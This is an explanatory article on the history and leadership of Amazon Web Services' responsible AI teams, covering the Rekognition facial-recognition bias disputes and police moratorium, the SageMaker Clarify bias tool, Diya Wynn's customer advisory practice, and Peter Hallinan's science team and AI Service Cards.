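# The responsible AI teams at Amazon Web Services: history, structure and leadership

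## The first teams and the dispute over facial recognition, 2018 to 2021

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations over the internet. The software includes artificial intelligence (AI) services that transcribe speech, read documents or analyse images. Amazon uses "responsible AI" to mean work on qualities such as fairness, safety, privacy, explainability and transparency in AI systems. People at AWS have done this work since the late 2010s, in two groups that both used the name. Diya Wynn started a practice that advises AWS customers, and Peter Hallinan came to lead a science team that studies and tests AWS's own AI services. By December 2026 Amazon was also recruiting for a central responsible AI team for the whole company.

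### What AWS sells, and what responsible AI covers

The AWS presentation *Responsible AI in Practice* (Sephus, 2022) sorts the company's AI products into layers. The top layer consists of finished services, such as Amazon Transcribe for speech and Amazon Rekognition for images. The next layer is Amazon SageMaker, where customers build and train their own models, and below that are the chips and basic software on which everything runs. A customer of a finished service sends it a recording or photograph through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another, and gets an answer back. The customer never sees the model or its training data.

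AWS has limited control over how customers use its services. In Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild*, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, two academics who work part-time for Amazon, call this the "last mile" problem. They imagine a hospital where doctors dictate notes to an AWS transcription service on a floor with new imaging equipment that hums at an unusual frequency. If no training or test recording contained that hum, AWS could have tested the service carefully and still have missed a possible rise in errors, which may be larger for some accents than for others.

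Amazon has expanded its list of what responsible AI includes. Sephus's 2022 slides list six "dimensions": explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and security, governance, and transparency. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the company filed with the OECD, also lists safety, controllability and veracity. Each dimension stands for a practical question. For fairness, Sephus asks whether a system performs worse for some parts of the population in ways that cause harm. The dimensions can conflict. For example, coarser data protect privacy but may make a model's behaviour harder to explain.

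It is harder to establish who does this work inside Amazon, because the company publishes no organisation chart for it. Outsiders have to piece the structure together from job titles, job advertisements, interviews and official filings. A title on a paper or a slide shows someone's role at one date but not whom they reported to. People write their own biographies and may overstate their part, and Amazon may not have filled the posts it advertised. Filings deserve more weight because the company is answering a public body, but they are general. In its 2025 report to the OECD, for example, Amazon mentions a central Responsible AI Governance team but not who leads it or how large it is. The roles and titles below are documented, but the reporting lines are mostly inferred.

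### The ACLU's test of Rekognition

Rekognition drew more criticism in these years than any other AWS service. It can describe a face (smiling, wearing glasses, probably female) and search a collection of photographs for a matching face. AWS sold it to police, among others. In June 2018, Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, asking the company to stop selling it to police, according to a timeline in the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*.

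The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published its own test of Rekognition on 26 July 2018. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the service and searched them for every sitting member of Congress, using the default settings. The test, which cost $12.33, wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested.

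Eleven of the false matches, nearly 40 percent, involved members of colour, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. With 535 seats, that is a false-match rate of roughly 10 percent for members of colour and 4 percent for other members. The counts are too small for the exact ratio to mean much, but earlier academic research had found a gap in the same direction.

AWS replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and returns those above a threshold, which the customer can change. The default was 80 percent. A spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) said this was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that AWS guided police to use at least 95 percent. A day after the test came out, Matt Wood, general manager of deep learning and AI at AWS, recommended 99 percent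 in a post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Wood added that AWS had rerun the test at that level against a collection of faces 30 times larger and found no misidentifications.

Both results can be true, because the ACLU used the default threshold and Wood followed AWS's advice to change it. Which result matters more depends on the threshold police departments actually used, and neither test covered that. A stricter threshold also discards some correct matches, which a count of false matches leaves out. AWS had given two different recommendations for police within two days, while the product's default remained 80 percent.

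### The 2019 audit

Academic researchers next tested a different function, telling men's faces from women's. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined whether publicly naming companies makes them fix their products. An earlier audit, Gender Shades, had measured how well services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii (Face++) performed this task. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the measurement on those three companies and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. They chose Amazon because it was promoting Rekognition to police.

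The test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, consists of portraits of members of parliament. It was far better balanced than other collections of the time, with women making up 44.6 percent of the faces and darker-skinned people 46.4 percent. Each service had to label every face male or female, and its error rate was the share of wrong labels among the faces it detected.

Rekognition was wrong on 8.66 percent of faces overall. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men but was wrong on 31.37 percent of darker-skinned women. The three companies from the first audit had all released new versions by then, and their overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had narrowed to 1.52 points for Microsoft, 3.6 for Face++ and 16.71 for IBM. Nobody had run the same test on Rekognition in 2017, so the audit could not show whether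 it was getting better or worse, only that it now trailed the companies in the first audit.

Wood responded in January 2019 in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, calling the research misleading. Wood wrote that guessing a face's gender is facial analysis, whereas police use facial recognition, which relies on different technology and training data. The distinction is valid and limits what the audit can prove about wrongful arrests, but facial recognition has also shown racial disparities. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied 189 algorithms and found that, in one-to-one matching, false positives were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Those results do not show how Rekognition compared, and Wood's post had explained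 that nobody could download the service for testing outside AWS.

Wood also objected that the researchers had not stated a confidence threshold. They had taken whichever label scored higher, as a customer who acts on every answer would. IBM's case shows how much a threshold can matter. Counting only answers above 99 percent confidence, IBM reported an error of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on a replica of the benchmark, compared with the auditors' 16.97 percent. Discarding low-confidence answers lowers the error rate, but someone still has to decide what happens to the people whose faces produced them.

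The reply ended with AWS's own test results. Wood wrote that the auditors had tested a version that AWS had since replaced. AWS had tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, using 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. A separate matching test against a million faces gave no false positives at the 99 percent threshold. The post doesn't give error rates by group, and it sorts people by ethnicity while the audit sorted them by skin tone, so readers cannot compare the two results directly. More than seventy AI researchers, including a Turing Award winner, later signed a statement backing the audit. An essay in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) treats Amazon's reply as a campaign to discredit two Black women.

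### The moratorium on police use

On 10 June 2020 Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for one year. Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, reported the decision in the context of the nationwide protests over racial injustice that followed the killing of George Floyd. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, noted that Amazon did not say why it acted then. The company said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules. Organisations searching for missing or sexually exploited children kept their access, according to DW's *Amazon bars police use of facial recognition tech* (2020). The ACLU (2020), which had campaigned against the sales since 2018, remarked that Amazon had taken two years to take this step.

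Six days after the announcement, Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, asked how Amazon would implement the moratorium in *06.16.20 Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos* (Gomez, 2020). He was one of the 28 members of Congress whom Rekognition had falsely matched. He also sent again a list of questions that he said Amazon had largely ignored for nearly two years.

In May 2021 Amazon extended its ban on police use of its facial recognition software "until further notice" (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). AFP reported that the company did not elaborate. Five years later, Congress was still at the proposal stage. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a reintroduced bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit authorisation from Congress for biometric systems.

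The moratorium applied only to police, and Amazon kept selling Rekognition to other customers. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for analysis with the service, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. AWS replied that it could not see customers' workloads. Saunders (2026) reported in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* that a group of employees started a petition against such sales in November 2026.

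### The early scientists

Wood spoke for AWS in both rounds of the dispute and signed the 2019 reply as "general manager of artificial intelligence at AWS". Judging by that title, Wood ran AWS AI, the part of AWS that built its machine learning services, but may well have reported to a more senior executive. The people who worked on fairness day to day were less visible.

Krishnaram Kenthapadi was a Principal Scientist at AWS AI. According to Kenthapadi, in the biography *Krishnaram Kenthapadi*, the job included leading the "fairness, explainability, privacy, and model understanding initiatives" of the AWS AI platform. Kenthapadi had come from LinkedIn, where the work included a fairness-aware version of the company's search for job candidates, and left AWS for Fiddler AI, which sells tools for monitoring models. The description of the AWS job does not establish that Kenthapadi headed a department,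 and the biography does not include the number of people who took part in the initiatives.

Nashlie Sephus was Principal Tech Evangelist at Amazon AI in 2022, a title that suggests the job involved explaining the technology to outsiders as much as building it. Sephus's slides reflect the Rekognition dispute. They reproduce press headlines about facial recognition, including San Francisco's ban on it, and the closing lessons include testing across intersections of groups and accounting for confidence thresholds.

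One slide uses invented numbers to show why intersections matter. Among 16 single people, 7 get a good outcome and 9 a bad one, and the same is true of 16 married people, so a test by marital status finds no disparity. Splitting both groups by employment reveals one. In two of the four resulting groups, 7 out of 10 people get a good outcome, while in the other two, none of the 6 people do. The audit of Rekognition had found its worst error rate in the same way, by looking at darker-skinned women separately from women in general.

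Kearns and Roth, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, joined AWS AI in 2020 as Amazon Scholars, academics who also work part-time for the company. They had published mathematical definitions of fairness and algorithms to enforce them. Much of that research assumes that the data include each person's demographic group, as loan records might. Speech recordings lack this information, so according to Kearns and Roth, AWS compared error rates across accents and dialects, using samples it gathered from representative speakers and transcribed word by word.

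None of these people gives the Rekognition dispute as the reason they joined AWS. Kearns and Roth write that they came to help with "ongoing" responsible AI efforts, so some of that work began before they arrived. They also acknowledge that AWS had been "on the receiving end of such critical publicity in the past", without naming Rekognition. The remark shows that scientists at AWS knew of the criticism and took it seriously, but not that AWS created their jobs because of it. In 2019 Wood had dismissed outside "tests" that did not follow the service's intended use, but about four years later Kearns and Roth called outside testing healthy and compared it to the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who find security flaws.

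Amazon also paid for fairness research outside the company through Fairness in AI, a three-year, $20 million programme it funded with the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Amazon reported in its 2025 filing that the programme supported 70 faculty members at more than 40 institutions and led to 283 publications. The funding averaged roughly $286,000 per faculty member, a substantial sum for the field. The publication count does not measure how much of the work was used in AWS's products.

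### SageMaker Clarify, 2020 to 2026

The clearest product of the early group was SageMaker Clarify, a tool that AWS launched in December 2020 and that Kenthapadi helped shape from the start. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool's purpose and design. The paper lists 21 authors, with Kenthapadi last, which gives a rough idea of how many people contributed to the project. Clarify served customers who trained their own models in SageMaker, but it did not let them inspect finished services such as Rekognition.

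Free tools for measuring bias already existed, but customers told AWS that using them was tedious. They had to leave their usual software, write code to join the pieces, and assemble screenshots for their compliance departments. Clarify measured bias in one job. The customer supplied a dataset, picked the columns that held the group and the outcome, and chose the measures. Clarify first computed bias in the data. It then started a separate copy of the model, to avoid disturbing the one in live use, and computed bias in the predictions.

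Take a bank that has approved 60 of 100 applicants from group *a* and 40 of 100 from group *d*, the group that may be at a disadvantage. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.40. Clarify's "difference in positive proportions in labels" subtracts the second from the first:

DPL = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

Zero would mean equal rates. Suppose the bank trains a model on these decisions and the model approves 65 of the first group and 35 of the second. The same subtraction on the model's predictions, DPPL, gives 0.30, so the model has widened the gap in its training data. A third measure, disparate impact, divides the second group's approval rate by the first's. Here 0.35 / 0.65 is about 0.54, so members of group *d* get loans at little more than half the rate of group *a*.

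Other measures can lead to the opposite conclusion. Recall difference compares the groups by the share of applicants who would repay that the model approves. If 60 people in group *a* and 40 in group *d* would repay, and the model approves only those people, recall is 100 percent in both groups and the difference is zero, but DPPL is still 0.20. Whether that model is fair depends on what one thinks a lender owes its applicants. Hardt and colleagues say that choosing a measure takes human judgement and that no system can remove every bias at once.

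Their own example, which used Clarify to compare foreign workers with everyone else in 1,000 German credit applications, shows another difficulty. The past decisions were nearly equal for the two groups (DPL of −0.055), yet a model trained on them had a disparate impact of 0.73 against foreign workers. But foreign workers made up about 97 percent of the applications. The comparison group had only about 30 people in the whole dataset, and fewer in the test set, so the 0.73 is based on very few people.

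Clarify could also explain predictions using SHAP, a method from game theory that treats each input (savings, loan amount, length of loan) as a player in a team and estimates how much the result changes, on average, when that player joins. In the first few months after launch, explanations accounted for 64 percent of Clarify jobs and bias measures for 36 percent. AutoPilot, another SageMaker feature, which builds models without much human input, automatically generated 54 percent of the explanation jobs. Customers could also schedule either kind of analysis and receive an alert when a live model drifted from its earlier results. This monitoring made up 42 percent of jobs.

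AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, along with many other SageMaker features, so the closure is weak evidence of a retreat from bias testing in particular. Existing customers kept their access, and in *Clarify availability change* AWS promises them continued work on security and availability but no new features. AWS tells new customers to calculate the bias measures themselves with general data-analysis software, since the formulas are "standardized arithmetic", and to use the SHAP library directly. It offers open-source examples of how to connect these parts and schedule them. The examples save customers some of the work, but much of it is the integration that Clarify's designers had set out to remove in 2020. For large AI models, AWS names Amazon Bedrock Evaluations as a managed replacement, but states that it does not cover bias testing of conventional models such as the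 bank's.

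## The customer practice started by Diya Wynn, 2019 to 2026

Customers using Clarify still had to choose a measure of bias and decide what to do about the result. Diya Wynn's practice at AWS helped with decisions like these, advising organisations that were building products on AWS's AI services. A practice is a team that specialises in one subject or industry and works directly with customers.

### How the practice began

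Wynn joined AWS in 2017 after working in start-ups and consulting. At first she helped organisations move to the cloud and prepare their staff for the change. AWS's *Responsible AI for the greater good* (2024), an employee profile, dates the idea for the practice to around 2019. Wynn was thinking about how to prepare her two sons for the future workforce, and noticed a lack of diverse voices among the people shaping AI. Any Amazon employee may submit a written proposal to the company's leaders, and Wynn submitted one for AWS to guide its customers in using AI responsibly. The leaders approved and funded it.

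Wynn described some of the groundwork in *AWS and the Journey to Responsible AI with Diya Wynn*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud recorded in late 2022 at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. AWS staff who worked with customers were surveyed about the questions they were hearing. Customers wanted to know what other companies were doing, which tools would reduce bias and what to consider about privacy. Wynn added that AWS did not have all the answers and that few companies had figured out responsible AI.

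The practice most likely began in 2020. In an AWS-sponsored article in Essence, Wynn recalls making the case for it that year to the leaders of Professional Services, AWS's consulting arm. In May 2024 the newsletter The AI Economy reported that she had set up the practice four years earlier. Both dates probably come from Wynn, so they only weakly confirm each other, but other evidence is consistent with them. An early biography, GenWNow's *Diya K. Wynn*, gives her title as Principal Machine Learning Ethicist and mentions events of 2020. AWS also offered assessments to customers through a contact form, *Contact our Responsible ML Experts*, that seems to date from 2021.

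The practice therefore began in the middle of the Rekognition dispute. Wynn did not name the dispute as a reason for the practice, but she said in 2022 that customers had grown more concerned about AI over the previous five years or so. Her examples of what was at stake included someone being misidentified and wrongly arrested.

### What the practice did

One of the team's first tasks was to write a framework so that advisers could take every customer through the same process. The aim was to find risks early and make better-informed choices about how to use AI. The World Economic Forum's biography *Diya Wynn* calls the framework AWS Ratio. This is probably a later name for the "AWS Responsible AI framework" on the 2021 contact form, since the two had the same purpose.

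The framework covered a customer's people and processes as well as its technology. In *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly*, a 2023 interview with Tech Brew, Wynn explained how this worked for fairness. While designing the product, the customer first decides what would count as fair for that use. It then looks for data that match the definition, trains its staff to recognise bias, and tests whether the system performs equally well for different groups. Clarify could do part of the testing.

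Wynn gave Tech Brew two examples of this work, without naming the customers. An insurance company knew that its data contained bias and wanted its staff to understand the problem, so the practice put together a training programme, partly from AWS's internal material. A cosmetics company had lost its in-store advice during the pandemic and wanted to recommend products using computer vision, software that analyses images. The practice advised it on handling feedback and on making the system work for all the customers it hoped to serve. Wynn did not give results for either project.

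Essence also mentions John L. Scott, an estate agency that used AWS's machine learning to find racially restrictive language in property deeds so that homeowners could strike it out. The article does not connect the project with Wynn's practice.

The advice changed only a little when generative AI became popular. Wynn told Tech Brew that ChatGPT had made customers more aware of responsible AI and raised questions about copyright, but that the core of the advice was the same. In a presentation published by the Texas Department of Information Resources, AWS (2023) recommended narrow, specific uses, staff education, a risk assessment, repeated testing, and governance policies that make someone accountable. Two years later Wynn was still telling organisations to begin with principles, support from their leaders, and education. She added that a small start-up should not copy everything a global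 company does.

A team of advisers could reach only a small fraction of AWS's customers. In early 2024 AWS counted more than 100,000 customers for its AI services, while Wynn had held "hundreds of conversations" with customers, partners, scientists and academics. Even if each conversation had been with a different customer, she would have reached less than 1 percent of them.

Wynn created the Responsible AI Champions programme as one way to extend the practice's reach. It taught AWS staff from several disciplines about responsible AI and the company's strategy for it. Staff learned in cohorts and then took the material back to their teams and customers. AWS has described the champions as a global team of experts, though they seem to have kept their ordinary jobs. The AWS profile does not include the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how much the programme added.

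### Its place in AWS

Wynn made her original case to Professional Services, and an undated AWS e-book places the company's responsible AI experts there. By late 2022 she was Senior Practice Manager in Responsible AI for the AWS Machine Learning Solutions Lab, which paired customers' teams with machine learning specialists from AWS. She still had that title when Screaming in the Cloud released its episode in March 2023.

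According to CRN's *AWS Loses Generative AI GM And Amazon Bedrock Leader*, Vasi Philomin managed the Lab and was responsible for Amazon Bedrock, the service through which customers use large AI models made by Amazon and others. The job titles suggest that the practice may have come under the same executive as one of AWS's main AI products, if he held both roles while Wynn was at the Lab.

In June 2023 AWS launched another organisation for customers, the Generative AI Innovation Center. Amazon's *AWS Announces Generative AI Innovation Center* put the investment at $100 million and listed Ryanair and Lonely Planet among the first customers. The Center offered advice on using generative AI responsibly from the start, as insideHPC's *AWS Investing $100M in Generative AI Center* (2023) reported. By the end of 2025 it had 500 specialists and had completed more than 1,200 projects, about two-thirds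 of which had gone into live use, according to MENA Tech's *From pilots to production*. Those figures cover all the Center's work, of which responsible AI was only a part.

The Center was recruiting its own responsible AI specialists by late 2024. AWS's *Responsible AI Data Scientist, Generative AI Innovation Center* advertises a job guiding customers, mainly on Bedrock, with up to 40 percent travel. Amazon's *Sr. Responsible AI Data Scientist, Generative AI Innovation Center*, for a more senior version of the job, was online at about the same time. The work was more technical than most of what Wynn had described. It included filtering harmful content, removing sensitive data, and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

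The same advertisement includes a description of AWS Sales, Marketing, and Global Services, the organisation responsible for revenue, adoption and growth. This implies that the job belonged to the sales side of AWS. AWS did not mention Wynn or the practice in the advertisement, so the Center may have absorbed the practice or hired its own specialists.

Wynn moved to public policy between the middle of 2024 and the end of 2025. AWS called her "Responsible AI Lead" in February 2024, and in June of that year *Diya Wynn* (Werbach, 2024) still introduced her as the leader of a team that helped customers. In an interview at re:Invent 2025, published by MENA Tech as *Responsible AI is everybody’s job*, she said "My role is in public policy". *How AWS Is Building Trust Into Responsible AI Adoption* (Tech Talks Daily, 2025), recorded at the same conference, introduced her as Principal for Responsible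 AI and Global AI Public Policy.

Speaker biographies narrow the date only slightly. Ragan Training's *Diya Wynn* gives the title "Principal, Responsible AI, Public Policy" and lists her as a speaker since 2025, but the organisers may have updated the title later. ASU+GSV Summit's undated *Diya Wynn* has "Principal, Responsible AI Lead", which was probably her title in between. Both state that she "started and led" AWS's customer engagement on responsible AI. The past tense is weak evidence that she had left the practice, because Ropes & Gray's *International IP Summit Biographies* used the same words in 2023, when she was still running it.

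Wynn was already meeting legislators in 2023, according to the Ropes & Gray biography. The public policy department had also worked on responsible AI before she joined it. In about late 2022, AWS joined the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI systems against standards, and Nicole Foster, a director of public policy, gave the company's statement.

It is unclear who has run the practice since Wynn moved, or whether it still exists as a separate team. Taimur Rashid was managing director of the Innovation Center in late 2025, and ITPro's *Inside AWS’ support for customer AI adoption* names Sri Elaprolu as the Center's global head, but both roles cover the whole Center.

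AWS has continued to advise customers. AWS's *Generative AI Innovation Center* lists a service that uses a customer's own policies to identify gaps and suggest remedies. The Center has also developed AI Risk Intelligence, a tool that automates part of the governance of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The posts collected in AWS's *Segolene Dessertine-Panhard* describe the tool and advise companies on governance. Amazon's *Senior Generative AI Strategist, Generative AI Innovation Center* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the Center was still hiring people to work with customers alongside AWS's sales, service and consulting teams.

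### What Wynn led and could influence

Wynn led a team that advised AWS customers on how they used AI. An AWS page about its inclusion work says that she "leads customer engagements", while Peter Hallinan "leads initiatives in the science and practice of responsible AI". Tech Brew introduced her as "the person in charge" of making sure that AI on AWS "is created and used responsibly", and a 2023 conference biography, MIT Technology Review's *Diya Wynn*, says she leads "Responsible AI for Amazon Web Services", but both go on to describe her work with the customer team. Tech Brew's introduction is too broad because her role did not cover the creation of AWS's own services.

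In 2025 Wynn told MENA Tech that AWS teams share the work, with some evaluating and testing systems alongside the groups that build them and others checking whether the company complies with new rules. In an undated job advertisement, Amazon described an internal role outside the practice, for a responsible AI specialist in AWS Compliance & Security Assurance who would work directly with service teams.

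According to The AI Economy, Wynn cited Clarify and the AI Service Cards, AWS's public documents on the uses and limits of its AI services, as early work her team had helped bring about. Clarify came out in December 2020, within a year of Wynn's pitch, so the practice could have had little time to shape it, though the team may well have passed on what customers wanted. In the 2022 podcast, she placed such tools "on our product side" and said they complemented her team's work. Discussing the Service Cards in the same podcast, she credited AWS's teams with testing the models and examining the data.

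The practice had most influence over customers' own choices. An adviser could persuade a company to test its system on more groups of people, or to have a person review uncertain results. In the Rekognition dispute, for example, much had depended on the confidence threshold that a police department chose. Such advice could prevent harm even if AWS didn't change the underlying service. But only customers who worked with AWS's advisers received it, and those customers could ignore it.

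Advisers could also report customers' problems to the teams that built the services. In the 2024 advertisement, AWS expected its responsible AI data scientist to work closely with Bedrock's engineers and influence their plans. When AWS announced its *Responsible AI Lens*, published guidance for organisations that build and oversee AI systems, it credited solution architects, who work with customers, as well as its responsible AI scientists. Such influence depends on persuading the product teams. Neither Wynn's titles nor the advertised duties imply a power to delay a launch or stop a sale.

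AWS made its best-known decision to stop a sale, the 2020 moratorium on certain police uses of computer vision, outside Wynn's practice. When MENA Tech asked Wynn where she drew the line, she gave the moratorium as an example and explained that "the risk and potential for misuse outweighed the benefits". Amazon had not said in 2020 why it was acting then. Wynn was proposing the practice that year, and she did not claim any part in the decision.

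The practice sat in consulting, and the later specialists sat in sales. Both functions existed to help customers use more of AWS's technology, which also gave the practice and the specialists mixed incentives. AWS's 2023 slides list "Accelerate adoption" among the benefits of building responsibly. AWS's *Governance by design* cites a McKinsey survey in which 42 percent of companies with established responsible AI programmes reported better efficiency. That is a correlation based on companies' own reports, and well-run companies may be more likely to have such programmes.

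Good advice often helps AWS's sales, because a customer whose system fails in public may give up on AI. The two conflict when the best advice is not to build the system. Wynn has said that responsible AI gives an organisation permission to say no, but in both of the customer projects she described, AWS helped the company go ahead.

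## The science team and the arrival of generative AI, 2022 to 2024

While Wynn's practice advised customers, an AWS science team studied and tested the company's own AI services. Peter Hallinan was leading this work by 30 November 2022, when AWS published its first AI Service Cards. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same day. Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, soon raised problems that tests of older services did not cover.

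### Peter Hallinan

Hallinan has three degrees from Harvard, including a doctorate. According to TEDAI's 2025 conference biography, *Peter Hallinan*, he built computer vision products for blind and partially sighted people at Blindsight, a company that Amazon bought. His AWS biography mentions Blindsight as an example of his entrepreneurship, so he may have been a founder, but neither biography confirms it.

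AWS has not published the date on which he took the job. The earliest firm evidence is the blog post in which AWS launched the Service Cards, where his biography says he leads the work alongside a team of experts. By November 2025 AWS was calling him Director of Responsible AI, in charge of "an organization". He may have been promoted in between, or AWS may just have started to print his title.

The same blog post is the best evidence of whom Hallinan reported to. Its other author was Vasi Philomin, then a vice president in AWS AI, whose biography lists "Responsible AI" among the areas he ran. Hallinan therefore probably reported to Philomin, directly or through someone else. The list also includes the Machine Learning Solutions Lab, where Wynn's practice was based, so both groups that used the name "responsible AI" seem to have been under one vice president in late 2022. Philomin also ran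 Amazon Transcribe, the speech service, according to the list. If this reading is right, he was responsible for both Transcribe and the scientists who assessed it.

A year later Philomin was vice president of generative AI. He and Hallinan wrote AWS's *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation*, where his biography mentions Bedrock and other products but not responsible AI. Hallinan's team may have moved to another executive by then, or the biography may just be shorter.

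### The AI Service Cards

AWS (2022) announced the first three cards at re:Invent. They covered face matching in Rekognition, identity document reading in Amazon Textract, and US English transcription in Transcribe. Kearns told Reuters that the decision to issue them followed privacy and fairness audits of Amazon's software (Dastin and Dave, 2022, *Amazon to warn customers on limitations of its AI*). Amazon started with services that touched on sensitive demographic issues.

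Each card has four parts: basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design (including some test results), and advice on deployment. In the Rekognition card, for example, AWS warned customers that the service does not support matching faces too blurry for a person to recognise. AWS had made points about proper use when replying to critics during the dispute over Rekognition, but a card lets customers read this information before they build anything. Someone who had worked on similar documents at two large companies told Reuters it was hard to keep them short enough to read but detailed and up to date.

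Researchers had proposed "model cards" in 2018 to document single trained models. A service card covers a feature that customers use through an API, where the quality of the result depends on more than one model. Transcribe picks out acoustic features, generates candidate strings of words, and ranks them by how plausible they are as language. Errors can come from any of these steps, or from the microphone, the room and any specialised vocabulary, which the customer controls. At the same conference, AWS launched a separate tool, SageMaker Model Cards, for customers' own machine learning projects.

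AWS published this kind of document years after IBM, and Google had released more detail about some of its training data. Svetlana Sicular, an analyst at Gartner, told VentureBeat that Amazon had once "denied responsible AI" and was now catching up, though she called the cards very good first steps. Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that the public should not depend on companies' goodwill for basic details of influential systems, and called for more industry standards. Her objection applies especially to the test results, because AWS chooses which ones to publish.

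### How AWS tested speech transcription

The card published as AWS's *Amazon Transcribe* (2024) describes the service as it was in November 2023. AWS compares each transcript with one made by a human listener. In the card's example, a speaker says "This system can really recognize speech" and the service returns "This system can wreck a nice beach". Three of the seven returned words are correct, which is a precision of 0.43. The same three are half of the six words spoken, a recall of 0.50. A measure called F1 combines the two:

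F1 = 2 × 0.43 × 0.50 / (0.43 + 0.50) = 0.46

AWS also uses the word error rate, which divides the number of corrections a transcript needs by the number of words spoken. This transcript needs at least four (replace three words and delete one), so its rate is 4/6, or 67 percent.

AWS compares accuracy across accents because recordings have no demographic labels. Kearns and Roth added in Amazon Science in late 2023 that guessing race from a voice might be unwise, and that accent is easier to detect and more directly affects whether the service recognises a word. North American English alone has dozens of regional accents, and second-language speakers add many more.

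They also wanted ordinary speakers, because professional actors, though quicker to record, speak more clearly than most people. AWS varied the background noise and the phones used for recording. Accent is only weakly related to age or gender, so equal accuracy across accents does not guarantee equal accuracy for men and women. AWS therefore used speakers' self-reported demographic details for some of the data.

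On one dataset, AWS compared 65 groups defined by age, ancestry, gender and regional dialect, some combining two attributes, such as men under 45. F1 was at least 92 percent for every group. This is a better test than an overall average, but AWS doesn't give the size of the dataset or each group's score. Groups at 92 and 98 percent would both satisfy the claim, even though the first would fall short of a perfect score by about four times as much.

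The results also apply only to recordings like those in the test. AWS contrasts a television talk show, which has good microphones and several voices on one channel, with a call centre, where each caller has a separate channel and speaks without a script. Error rates will probably differ between the two even if both customers use Transcribe perfectly. AWS tells customers to test the service on their own recordings, repeat the tests over time, and consider human review when a decision affects someone's rights or access to essential services. Kearns and Roth drew the same lesson from their example of the hospital with humming equipment. More training data can fix a known problem, but the work never ends because customers keep finding new uses.

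The card says that teams building services repeat a cycle in which they test on several datasets, raise accuracy for the groups with the worst results, improve the datasets and test again. Responsible AI scientists and data experts advise on the design and later assess how the team carried it out. AWS does not give a minimum score for launch or say whether the scientists can delay a launch.

### New problems and new tools in 2023

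Much of a generative model's output has no right answer, unlike a transcript, which a listener can check against what the speaker said. In *Responsible AI in the generative era*, Kearns compared generative models with a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. A lender can choose a measure of fairness for the loan model and check it by counting, as Clarify's users did.

A fairness rule for a language model might require it to continue a sentence about a Dr. Hanson studying a patient's chart with "he" and "she" about equally often. But the same rule might also have to cover nurses, firefighters, pilots and every other profession. It would need exceptions, for instance if the prompt mentions Dr. Hanson's beard or concerns a player in a women's basketball league. A slightly colder tone in texts about women would be even harder to measure. Privacy also becomes more difficult, because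 a model can copy a programmer's code and change only the variable names.

Kearns went on to list problems that narrow prediction models do not have:

- **Toxicity:** offensive or disturbing output, where people disagree about what counts and context matters.
- **Hallucinations:** plausible falsehoods, such as citations of papers by Kearns that do not exist.
- **Intellectual property:** output that repeats protected work or imitates an artist's style.
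- **Plagiarism and cheating:** essays and job applications that people pass off as their own.
- **Disruption of work:** changes to jobs, or the loss of them.

A team of scientists can build tests for insults and false citations, but it cannot decide how schools should mark essays or what copyright law should allow. Kearns concentrated on technical remedies and accepted that law and policy would also have a role.

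In July 2023 Amazon signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including outside testing and red teaming of its models. A week later, Hallinan's *Amazon Web Services Reaffirms its Commitment to Responsible Generative AI* listed six concerns for AWS's generative models: accuracy, fairness, intellectual property, appropriate use, toxicity and privacy. "Appropriate use" included filtering out requests for medical diagnoses or legal advice. Hallinan also wrote that AWS did not have all the answers.

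In October, Amazon described the testing in more detail in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its submission to the summit in Britain. The models tested were Titan, the Amazon-branded family then available through Bedrock. When a risk required knowledge that the development team lacked, Amazon brought in its responsible AI security experts or outside red-teaming firms. It also asked whether a malicious person could do more harm with Titan than with the internet alone, and concluded, without giving figures, that the models added no safety risk by that standard.

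At re:Invent that November, Hallinan and Philomin announced two tools that match remedies in Kearns's essay. Bedrock Guardrails filters what users send to a model and what the model returns, according to rules the customer sets. A bank could use it to stop its chatbot from giving investment advice. The other was an invisible watermark in every picture made by Titan Image Generator, to help people identify AI-generated images. Amazon reported in *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024) that customers could now check an image for the mark. Hallinan's name on the announcement does not establish that the science team built either tool.

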